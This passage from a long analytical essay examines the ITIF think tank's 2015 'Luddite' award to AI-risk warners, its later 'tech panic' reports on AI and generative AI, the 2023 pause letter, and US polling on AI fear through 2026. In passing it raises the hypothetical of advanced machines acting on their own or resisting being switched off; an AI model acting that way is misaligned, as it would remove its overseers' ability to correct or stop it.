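On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote, and described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had stirred up "fear and hysteria". Their share was well above the 10% that each of the ten nominees would have received in an even split. But anyone could vote and ITIF did not publish the number of votes, so the result is not evidence of what the public thought about AI.

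Atkinson then took back much of the insult. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said of Musk and Hawking, whom he called pioneers of science and technology. He accused them instead of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood by demonising AI in the popular imagination. He said it was hard to name anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe, but that Musk's inflammatory comments had set the field back two steps.

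This concession made the charge narrower and easier to defend. ITIF was now saying only that the winners' words would have bad effects, whatever they intended, and no longer that the winners opposed technology. Whether the words had those effects is a factual question that depends on what the winners had said, what the audience took from it, and what happened to the money.

### What the winners had said and signed

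Musk made his best-known remark in October 2014 at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he spoke "with unusual force", according to *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge printed the passage at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said. He compared its makers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon, which never works out.

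Just before his remark about the demon, Musk said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps international as well as national, so that nobody did something very foolish. ITIF did not quote this sentence when it gave him the award. It would have supported ITIF's case better than the remark about the demon did, because it shows that at least one of the winners wanted the state involved, and ITIF's worry was that fear would lead to regulation.

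Hawking gave his warning to the BBC that December. He said the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. In May 2015 he said machines could overtake humans within the next 100 years, which is close to Atkinson's "more like a century than a decade". Even if the two men had agreed on a date, they could still have disagreed about whether to begin preparing for it.

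Both famous warnings date from 2014, although ITIF gave the award for what people had done in 2015. The main events of 2015 were two open letters that made very different requests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology and was co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised both.

The first letter appeared in January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, counted more than 70 scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories, including Hawking, Musk and Russell. The organisers published the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and it is mild. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge and might include an end to disease and poverty, and that it was important to learn how to gain them "while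 avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or regulation. More than 11,000 people have signed it, including many who built the field, such as the founders of DeepMind, the research directors of Google and Microsoft, Yann LeCun, who heads Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some signatories, including LeCun, are well known for thinking the fear of extinction is overblown, while others, such as Bostrom, take it seriously. Signing the letter therefore doesn't show whether someone is an alarmist.

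The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* of 28 July 2015, did call for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control", such as a small armed helicopter that hunts down people who meet certain criteria. It predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and that an arms race would follow if any major military power went ahead with them. Because the weapons needed no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. The warning was about people using obedient machines against each other, not about machines escaping human control.

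ITIF gave the weapons ban a separate nomination and rebuttal. Atkinson argued that robots would save soldiers' lives, and that engineers might program the robots to attack only known enemy combatants, which could also reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo's writer found the second claim hard to believe, and added that any army has to assume its enemy will eventually develop such weapons too.

The signatories, however, shared Atkinson's fear of a backlash against AI. He expected the warnings to cause it, while they wrote that AI weapons could create "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits".

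Several journalists confused the two letters. Bolton (2016), in the Independent article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, counted the signatories of the weapons letter among the winners and said it warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, which it did not. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, likewise wrote that Musk and Hawking were in the "alarmists" category for signing a letter in July. The mistake is easy to make, because both men signed both letters and ITIF itself named Hawking in both nominations. But it gives the impression that the winners were chosen for demanding a ban, which was a separate, losing nomination.

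Musk's other activity in 2015 is hard to reconcile with the prize. In the week of ITIF's debate, he gave $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI, FedScoop reported. On 11 December, ten days before ITIF published its nominees, he and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit research company. The founders' statement, reprinted as the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), names Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and lists Musk among several donors who had together committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Musk was thus helping to found a laboratory to build advanced AI in the same month that ITIF nominated him for holding it back. The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo both noted that ITIF's nomination did not mention OpenAI.

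### The replies, and ITIF's best answer

Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They first attacked the label, pointing out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had both said superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. If Turing and Wiener were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, "then the word has lost its meaning". The line is good, but the argument is weak because an eminent inventor can still be wrong about the future. ITIF soon conceded the point about Musk and Hawking anyway.

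Their reply on timing is much better. Atkinson had said that the danger was far off, so it was premature to worry. Russell and Tegmark answered that this doesn't follow, because the hardest questions might take decades to solve. If a solution takes forty years and the machines arrive in fifty, the work has to start within ten. They also disputed that the date was settled, since AI researchers had given survey answers ranging from "never" to "not very far off".

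ITIF could have questioned whether such early research would be useful, since nobody in 2015 could describe the machines that might one day be dangerous, and work on the wrong design might be wasted. That is a fair reason to limit early spending but not to spend nothing, and Atkinson had already said in June that the work should be under way.

Russell and Tegmark added that safety research protects AI from the backlash that ITIF feared. They gave the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading played a part, as an example of a local failure that could reduce public confidence and slow the field down. They also said that ITIF had the facts about funding backwards, because AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate about its dangers intensified.

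Figures from ITIF's own affiliate support them. Hagemann (2016), in *2017 Policy Priorities*, quotes a report by the Center for Data Innovation, which put American venture capital for AI start-ups at $757 million in 2013, $2.18 billion in 2014 and $2.39 billion in 2015. Investment nearly tripled in 2014 and grew only about 10% in 2015, but one year's figure is far too little to show that Musk's remark of October 2014 caused the slowdown, and investment has since grown many times over. However, Atkinson was worried mainly about legislators and public research budgets, which these figures don't cover.

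Other critics objected to the use of ridicule. Andrew Maynard, who writes on technology and society, pointed out that ITIF had nominated Musk on the day his company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it safely back on Earth. In *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, Maynard (2015) wrote that "voicing concerns isn't the same as smashing the latest technology". He returned to the episode in 2023 in The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?*, where a heading again distinguished questioning technology from rejecting it.

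The writer for ACM Ubiquity compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, has argued that the fear of public humiliation made people less willing to take the risks that discovery needs. On this view, ITIF had borrowed a method with a record of harming innovation. The writer agreed with ITIF that some alarms are bogus, including those over genetically modified food, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors. He asked whether supporters of the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against ozone-destroying chemicals were Luddites as well. Few people now regret those treaties, which makes it hard to treat every call for restraint as hostility to progress.

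ITIF's best answer to all this is to build on its own concession, granting that the winners were distinguished, meant well and wanted AI to succeed, but arguing that the public heard a different message. The January letter was sober, but few people outside the field read it, while a great many heard AI compared to a demon. At the debate, Soares had blamed the press, complaining that he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator". ITIF can reply that people who talk about human extinction know how the press will cover it and share responsibility for the result.

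This is a reasonable point about rhetoric, and Musk's demon metaphor is a poor way to explain the problem of badly specified goals. It supports asking for more careful language, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or justify giving the prize to people who had merely signed a letter asking for research. The award also undercut the point by generating more headlines about an AI apocalypse. ITIF called the award annual, but it appears to have given it only for 2014 and 2015.

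### The 2016 report on five myths

Atkinson set out the full case in June 2016. In a report titled *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (2016), he argued that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors", tools that people use to improve their lives. Critics driven by "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" had filled a gap in public understanding, and politicians might act on what they said. He listed five myths and answered each:

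- On jobs, he held that AI would raise productivity modestly and have no effect on the overall number of jobs. Almost all AI is "narrow", built to do one thing well, so it replaces few whole occupations. Where it does cut costs, prices fall or wages rise, and people spend the difference on things that other people have to make.
- On the fear that AI will make people stupid, he accepted that some skills would fade, as horse-riding did after the car. What counts is whether machines make fewer errors than people, and he thought they must, or nobody would use them.
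- On privacy, he expected no effect, because the laws that already govern data would cover AI as well.
- On bias, he argued that most AI systems are less prejudiced than human decision-makers, and that when they do discriminate, the fault lies in the data or in the instructions people gave them.

These four answers deal with harms that people can measure and laws can correct, and they vary in quality. The second assumes that buyers can tell how often a system errs. The third is a claim about the law more than about AI. The title comes from the fifth myth, that smart machines will take over and might exterminate humanity. Atkinson first responded to it with a joke that we will be lucky if machines become "smart enough to make us a sandwich". He also made a three-step argument against it.

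He first argued that the people who feared extinction overstated the pace of progress, because growth in the processing power of silicon chips was slowing and because progress "outside of deep learning is relatively modest". Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of giving them rules. Excluding it undermines most of his claim, because the field's progress was coming from deep learning. A few months earlier, a deep-learning system from DeepMind had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and the AI systems of the following decade also came from deep learning.

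He then argued that machines and human minds are "completely different systems", so even major advances in computing are highly unlikely to produce humanity's intellectual capacity, imagination or adaptability. He relied on Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who also advised him on the report. Brooks argues that people "generalize from performance to competence". If a person can describe a photograph, we assume they could also answer questions about it or take a similar one. A program that describes photographs may be able to do nothing else, and observers who forget this will overrate it.

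Brooks was right that people were drawing careless inferences from particular systems, a common error in 2016. But that doesn't limit what later systems can do. A machine that was good enough at getting results could be dangerous without being imaginative in a human way. If anything, the difference between machines and minds should make people less confident that they can predict how a machine will behave.

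The last step is the most important because it is meant to still hold if the other two fail. Atkinson argued that even if people could build machines as intelligent as humans, the machines would remain under human control because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", with benefits that outweigh their drawbacks, as with every other technology on the market.

This is roughly true of ordinary products over time, because manufacturers learn from accidents, pay for the harm they cause and lose customers if they don't improve. Cars and aircraft became safer this way. These pressures are absent before the first serious accident, and they stop working if the accident is bad enough. The argument also treats "we" as a single careful buyer, but many companies and governments build AI in competition with each other. Each would get most of the gains from its own system and bear only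 a small part of the harm from a disaster. A developer who wants to build only safe machines also has to be able to tell which ones are safe, and Russell and Soares said that ability was missing.

Atkinson's policy advice is incompatible with the promise that nobody would build a dangerous machine. He asked governments to follow an "innovation principle": assume that AI will be fundamentally good, and address risks "if and when they arise" instead of slowing the technology down. That rule is defensible for technologies whose mistakes people can correct, but it means that governments address a risk only after somebody has built the machine that creates it.

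In the same pages, however, Atkinson called on governments to significantly increase support for research, including research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". The signatories of the January letter had requested nearly the same thing. This advice was wiser than his argument. If human control were as certain as the third step implies, there would be little reason to pay for such work, yet Atkinson apparently thought it was worth having.

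He also published the five myths in HuffPost as *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, timed for a White House discussion of AI and a large scientific conference. He wrote that Musk, Gates and Hawking had expressed concerns about "killer robots", in a passage about superintelligent machines that decide to do without humans. ITIF had kept the two subjects separate in its nominations six months earlier, but its president now mixed them up, much as the newspapers had.

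### AI joins the panic cycle

Atkinson warned in the 2016 report against "an AI techno-panic". That July, Ryan Hagemann, an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group in Washington, quoted the warning with approval in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Hagemann 2016, *Public Interest Comment*). He advised officials to avoid talking about "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios" and asked regulators to step in only when the prospect of harm became realistic enough to justify it.

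Hagemann gave a reason that ITIF had not spelled out, citing the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be assigned a probability, and uncertainty, which can't. Since nobody could quantify the danger of a runaway AI, he thought officials should not speak as though it were a known risk. That argument is sound, but he went on to recommend "dismissive skepticism", which treats an unknown probability as if it were close to zero. If the probability is unknown, it could be Soares's 5% or Atkinson's much lower figure.

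He also told the White House that regulation was unnecessary because the private sector was already thinking ahead. His evidence was OpenAI, which Musk co-chaired, and a technical research agenda that Soares had co-written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ITIF had accused both men of spreading panic about AI.

Hagemann did not mention ITIF's four-stage cycle in those comments, but he applied it to AI in April 2017, in *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence*. He was responding to a poll of 2,200 American adults in which 73% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 65% of independents wanted national regulation of AI. Thierer had placed AI in the Rising Panic stage, and Hagemann agreed, adding that the peak was still to come and that the frenzy "will inevitably pass". The poll partly supports ITIF's fear that public anxiety would produce demands for regulation, but it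 is not evidence that Musk or Hawking caused the anxiety. Hagemann himself guessed that the leading concerns were driverless cars, privacy and jobs.

Atkinson did the same in January 2018, when he testified before the Little Hoover Commission, which reviews the work of California's state government. In *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson (2018) renamed the privacy panic cycle the technology panic cycle and put AI in the Rising Panic stage, with "summoning the demon" as an example of that stage's imagery. Most of his testimony was about jobs, so the commissioners heard unemployment and extinction described as parts of one panic that would fade once people saw what AI could and couldn't do.

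He gave three reasons why AI was especially likely to cause panic. It can affect almost every industry, so almost anyone can imagine a disaster in their own. Its name suggests a human kind of intelligence. And it is so hard to understand that most people have "no common-sense way to judge" a claim like Musk's. The last reason is true, but it also means that most people can't judge Atkinson's reassurances about superintelligence.

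By then he had become much more skeptical. In December 2015 he had called full autonomy a debatable possibility that was "more like a century than a decade" away. In 2018, after two more years of rapid progress in deep learning, he told the commission that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, was about as likely to emerge in the next century as an asteroid was to destroy the Earth.

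## The 2023 report that called fear of generative AI a panic

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users and had prompted many alarmed headlines. The Center for Data Innovation responded on 1 May 2023 with *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023). Patrick Grady, a policy analyst, and Castro argued that the public was in a "tech panic" over generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music from a short instruction. They compared the reaction to earlier alarms about novels, jazz and the cinema, and advised lawmakers to pass no rules aimed at generative AI until the panic had subsided.

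### From privacy to every kind of fear

Grady and Castro kept the four stages and the curve of the 2015 privacy panic cycle. Atkinson had renamed it the technology panic cycle in 2018, and Grady and Castro added histories to match the broader name.

In the 2015 version of the theory, privacy advocates start the alarm, but in the 2023 version any "alarmist" can. The 2023 report says that established industries that feel threatened often lead in spreading the fears, and that politicians make them respectable by repeating them in hearings and draft bills. In the last stage, people ridicule the old fears, sometimes including the people who first spread them. The report's example is *Wired* magazine, which ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer" eight years later. However, the report's endnotes credit the articles to different writers, Bill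 Joy and Lucas Graves, so the example doesn't show a writer recanting.

A theory about privacy fears at least compares similar fears. Once the cycle covers every fear about every technology, the cases may have little in common except that people were afraid, so there is less reason to expect them to end the same way. Grady and Castro dealt with this by choosing three technologies that resemble generative AI. Printed books, recorded sound and films all have many uses, gave the public new kinds of content, and made content much cheaper to produce. They are therefore a sensible comparison for worries about what people will read, hear and watch.

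### Recorded sound

The history of recorded sound gives the most detail of the three for judging how a panic ends. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. The following year, *The New York Times* worried that nobody would dare to speak freely at home any more and suggested, presumably in jest, that something should be done to Edison "with a hemp rope". Early recordings were too poor to threaten live music, so there was little fear at first.

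That changed when recording improved and some artists began to live entirely off records. The composer John Philip Sousa attacked the new machines in an essay that Grady and Castro date to 1908 and treat as the point of panic. "Singing will no longer be a fine accomplishment," he wrote, and he thought recorded music would also spoil romance and discourage study. Grady and Castro call these worries overblown, but they accept that Sousa raised a legitimate question about whether companies that copied a composer's work "a thousandfold on their machines" were violating his rights.

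Musicians had more to worry about after 1927, when *The Jazz Singer* brought sound to the cinema, and again when jukeboxes began to provide cheap music in bars and hotels. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, unsuccessfully asked the Federal Radio Commission to limit the playing of records on air. James Petrillo, who later led the union, complained of musicians making recordings that nowhere else "does the workman create the machine which destroys him".

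Newspapers blamed jazz, which records had brought into people's homes, for delinquent girls (1922), suicides (1924), murder (1926) and physical ailments (1927). A physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro add that this alarm accompanied and worsened a racial panic about Black music, and they place the height of hysteria in this period.

A study of 796 American radio stations found that records filled 55.9% of music airtime by 1942. That year the musicians' union forbade its members to make recordings. In one poll, 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. After a Senate committee hearing, it agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties for its members. According to the report, fears then deflated and the country moved on.

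The jazz headlines are a clear example of a false alarm, but the musicians' fear about their jobs is a less clear one. Grady and Castro call that fear "clearly unfounded" by 1942 because records had not replaced live shows. Yet their own radio figure suggests that records had taken over most of the hours for which stations might otherwise have hired players. They add that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s, but this doesn't show what happened to a cinema violinist in 1930. Familiarity may have turned the public against the union, but the musicians stopped striking because they had won a share of the money, much as the victims of the Kodak won a right to sue.

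### Books and films

Printed books have a much longer history. In the fifteenth century, the abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote that a monk who stopped copying because of the printing press was "no true lover of the Scriptures". Wider alarm came only in the nineteenth century, when the output of the fastest presses rose from 480 to 90,000 pages an hour and cheap novels reached working-class readers. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders, and one reported that an 11-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a dime novel. By the early twentieth century, the remaining critics were warning about the dangers of reading in bed.

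Films alarmed officials because they were realistic and popular with young people. In 1907, Denmark's justice minister told police chiefs to watch for films that might corrupt their audience. The British Board of Film Censors started in 1913 with two rules, against nudity and the portrayal of Christ, and had seven by 1926. It banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*, and in 1932 some local authorities banned *Scarface*. In the United States, the studios' Production Code required films to uphold "Christian values".

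The report's best evidence for the cycle is that Herbert Samuel, a British home secretary, changed his mind about films. In 1916 he said that "demoralising" films were to a considerable extent responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, again as home secretary, he told Parliament that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. Sixteen years of experience seem to have reassured him, as the theory predicts. But the films he was judging in 1932 had been through the censor, so his experience was of a regulated cinema.

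Grady and Castro say in their introduction that policymakers did little to restrict these earlier technologies, "unlike today". Their chapter on film contradicts this, and so does their account of the 1980s, when Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the film board had not approved. The censorship helps their argument because much of it now looks foolish and shows that frightened officials write bad rules. But it also hurts the argument, because cinema became a mass medium worldwide while it was being censored, so bad early rules evidently don't always stop a technology from succeeding.

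### Who spreads the fear

Grady and Castro name four forces behind every tech panic, most of which have a counterpart in Thierer's earlier list:

- **Elitism.** Critics look down on cheap entertainment for the masses. One British minister compared cinemas to "tons of filthy literature".
- **Legacy industries.** Businesses and trades that a new tool threatens fight back, as the monks and the musicians' union did. More recently, a publishing executive called e-books "a stupid product".
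- **Antitech crusaders.** Authors, campaigners and repentant technology executives make a living from the perception of danger.
- **News media.** Editors compete for attention with ever more outlandish stories, such as the *Daily Star*'s report that robots "like The Terminator" could wipe out humanity.

Grady and Castro document the carelessness of campaigners and journalists fairly well. Access Now, a digital-rights group, claimed that Microsoft had trained a voice generator by secretly listening to people's calls on Teams, but the company had used a public collection of recordings. Grady and Castro also exaggerate, however. They write that *The New York Times* told its readers that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was alive and in love with a reporter. The headline in their endnote, "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive'", quotes the chatbot without endorsing its words.

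Grady and Castro's most pointed charge is that raising alarm about AI brings in money. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Soares later ran. The institute received nearly $15 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. They also suspected Musk of calling for a pause in AI development to slow down his competitors, since he had set up a rival AI company within a month.

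These are fair reasons to check what such people say, but several of ITIF's corporate donors also stand to gain if governments leave AI alone. If funding discredited a warning, it would discredit ITIF's reassurance too. It is better to check the claims against the evidence. The claim about Microsoft's voice generator was false because of what was in the training data, and people could find that out without knowing who funded Access Now.

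### Three lessons and a rule for lawmakers

The report ends with three lessons. Under the heading "The Sky Is Not Falling", Grady and Castro concede that many people in the past had legitimate concerns. They write that there may have been a risk even when the feared harm never happened, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". This is close to Henwood's criticism of the 2015 report, that a warning may fail to come true because people acted on it. The concession is also hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they write that the old fears either never came true or were clearly overblown.

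The report's next lesson is that "This Time Is Not Different". It argues that alarmists always claim the latest technology is unlike the others, often without knowing the history. When bicycles appeared, newspapers said they drove people insane and deranged women, but the technology critic Tristan Harris once said that nobody had been upset by them. His mistake doesn't show that the latest technology is like earlier ones. Some technologies really are different, and people would say "this time is different" about those too.

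In the last lesson, "Don't Overreact", Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to "hit pause" on any new law or regulation directly targeting generative AI until the final stage of the cycle, so that unwarranted fears don't dominate the debate. Where new rules are necessary, they wrote, those rules should deal with actual harms, not imaginary ones. They praised Britain for holding back and criticised the European Union and China for moving ahead.

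There is a good argument for some caution in regulating generative AI. In early 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed classing text generators as "high risk" in the EU's AI Act, which otherwise sorted systems by use. A chatbot that writes birthday poems would have been in the same legal category as software that screens job applicants. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT that March, and the Italian government called the ban unnecessary. The report's advice also left general laws on fraud, privacy and discrimination in force, since it covered only rules aimed specifically at generative AI.

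But judging by the report's own histories, lawmakers would have to wait decades for the final stage. For film, 25 years passed between the Danish minister's instruction and Samuel's change of mind. For recorded sound, more than 34 years passed between Sousa's essay and the end of the recording ban. For novels, it took most of a century. Grady and Castro date the early panic over generative AI to 2022, when an artist won a prize at a state fair with an AI-generated picture. If this panic lasted only as long as the one over film, the shortest of the three, lawmakers would have to wait until about 2047.

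The rule also doesn't distinguish justified fears from unjustified ones. The final stage arrives when the public no longer believes the warnings. If a warning is correct and people go on believing it, that stage never comes, and lawmakers following the rule never act. If the stage does come, hardly anyone will still be asking for a law. ITIF's own principles suggest a better rule, which is that officials should judge a technology on objective criteria and ignore the passions of the day. A lawmaker who waits for the public to calm down is letting those passions determine when to act. Evidence of harm can appear at any stage, so lawmakers should be able to pass a sound law while people are still afraid.

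### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, a few weeks before the report appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute had also organised the two open letters of 2015. By the time Grady and Castro wrote about the new letter, more than 25,000 people had signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Grady and Castro counted every signatory as an alarmist, and they described the letter as one to pause "the development of AI", which is broader than the "giant AI experiments" in its title.

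The letter asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Grady and Castro wrote that this question "echoes previous panics in the creative sector", but nothing in their histories resembles it, because nobody thought that a gramophone would act on its own or resist being switched off. Critics of novels, jazz and films feared what people might do after reading, listening or watching, and musicians feared for their wages. Petrillo's machine that destroys the workman comes closest, but he was talking about lost work.

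The choice of creative media therefore suits one half of the report much better than the other. The history of the dime novel is useful for judging whether computer-generated stories will corrupt the young or put an end to art, but it provides no evidence about whether people can control a machine more capable than they are. Grady and Castro needed a separate argument to extend their conclusion to the question of control.

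A week after the letter, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that it was too weak. He likened the danger to nuclear war and wanted governments to be prepared to bomb a rogue data centre. Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency, then made the nuclear comparison too. Grady and Castro replied that the comparison would not prove valid, "at least not anytime soon", but gave no technical reason for this forecast.

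The report added that if the nuclear comparison did hold, a pause would only let adversaries push ahead. This is a serious objection to any pause that rival countries refuse to join, and it doesn't depend on whether people have panicked about technology before. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. Governments that accepted the comparison could also conclude that they needed an agreement with their adversaries.

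### Yudkowsky's forecast for 2021

Grady and Castro also attacked Yudkowsky's record. They wrote that he had predicted "the Singularity" by 2021, and they defined the term as the end of humanity caused by the arrival of superhuman machines. Their endnote cites a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which supports the date but not the definition.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses the word to mean an "intelligence explosion". A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could design a better one still, until the latest machines were far more intelligent than humans. Someone can forecast a singularity in this sense without forecasting that everyone will die. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers, but also a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits.

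The prediction came from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, as a teenager. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines as clever as people were doing that research, they would take two years to double their own speed. At twice the speed, the next two years' worth of work would take them one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so in theory the speed becomes infinite within four years of the first human-level machine. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this at some point.

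Papworth's 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the opening of the essay. Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that the singularity would arrive in 2021. He then added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." He was looking forward to the singularity, but Grady and Castro presented his forecast as a prediction of doom.

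Yudkowsky had also withdrawn the forecast long before 2023. Chalmers says in a footnote, on the same page as the date, that Yudkowsky had marked the essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the estimate or the reasoning behind it. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

Garfinkel (2022) makes a fairer version of the criticism in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, arguing that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky, who has put the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone at close to 100%. Garfinkel calls Yudkowsky's forecasting record "at best fairly mixed". For example, Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to cause extinction in the near term, and he thought his own team could build human-level AI before 2010. Those failures are a good reason to discount his near-certainty. They are a much weaker reason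 to discount the 25,000 people who signed a letter he considered too weak, and they have no bearing on Russell's argument, which does not depend on him.

### Use and fear since 2023

Surveys can test one prediction of the cycle, that people fear a technology less as they use it and see its merits. *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, ITIF's May 2023 press release for the report, said the peak was near. More than three years later, there is enough polling to see whether fear has fallen.

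Use has spread. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, found that 49% used AI chatbots and 24% did so every day. The share who used ChatGPT had risen from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Pew changed the wording in 2026, having previously asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, but the share had already reached 34% in 2025 under the old wording. YouGov (2026) asked a broader question in mid-February 2026 and found that 63% of Americans had used AI of some kind, though only 23% used it regularly.

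Pew Research Center also runs the longest series on fear with nearly constant wording. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The 2021 version instead used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included an explanation of what they were. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The breakdown by age comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

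| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Ever use ChatGPT, all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

The first half of ITIF's curve fits these figures well. Concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just as ChatGPT became famous and Grady and Castro were describing a rising panic. The decline that ITIF predicted has not followed. Concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the share of Americans using ChatGPT had more than doubled. The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

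Overall concern has stayed flat, but it has moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has fallen every year since 2023, by 12 points in total, as ITIF would expect. Among adults under 30, it has risen by 13 points over the same period. These subgroups are smaller than the full sample, so their figures are less exact, but the changes are large. The rise among the young is a problem for the theory because younger people know the technology better. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. If familiarity were the main thing reducing fear, concern should have fallen fastest among the young.

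In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. At that point it was reasonable to say that fear was fading as ITIF's theory predicted, but the share rose to 39% in 2026. Over two years, the share who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI had grown from 64% to 70%. Fear again rose most sharply among adults under 30, from 36% to 47% in one year.

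Quinnipiac University (2026) found a shift in the same direction when it asked people about their own daily lives. The share of adults who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion dropped by seven points, but the share expecting more good than harm also fell, from 38% to 34%. Over the same period, the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

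About six in ten of the chatbot users whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed said chatbots helped their productivity, and only about one in ten said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 16% who expected a positive one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. ITIF was right that people would try the new tool and find it useful, but it assumed they would then stop worrying. Someone can be glad of help with an email and still fear what the same technology will do to the job market.

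Jobs are one of the main worries, and the evidence on whether familiarity with AI eases it is mixed. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in mid-May and found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. It suggested that younger people might know AI better, which would support ITIF. But in the Pew Research Center survey a month later, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier and about the same as the share of people aged 30 to 64.

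The polls are a limited test of ITIF's theory of public fear. They compare the whole public from year to year and don't follow individuals before and after they first use a chatbot, so they could miss a small calming effect on each new user if news about jobs or accidents alarmed everyone at the same time. The polls are also American, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. None of the questions is about extinction, so the polls don't show whether people worry about the danger in the pause letter.

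### The reply that the peak is still to come

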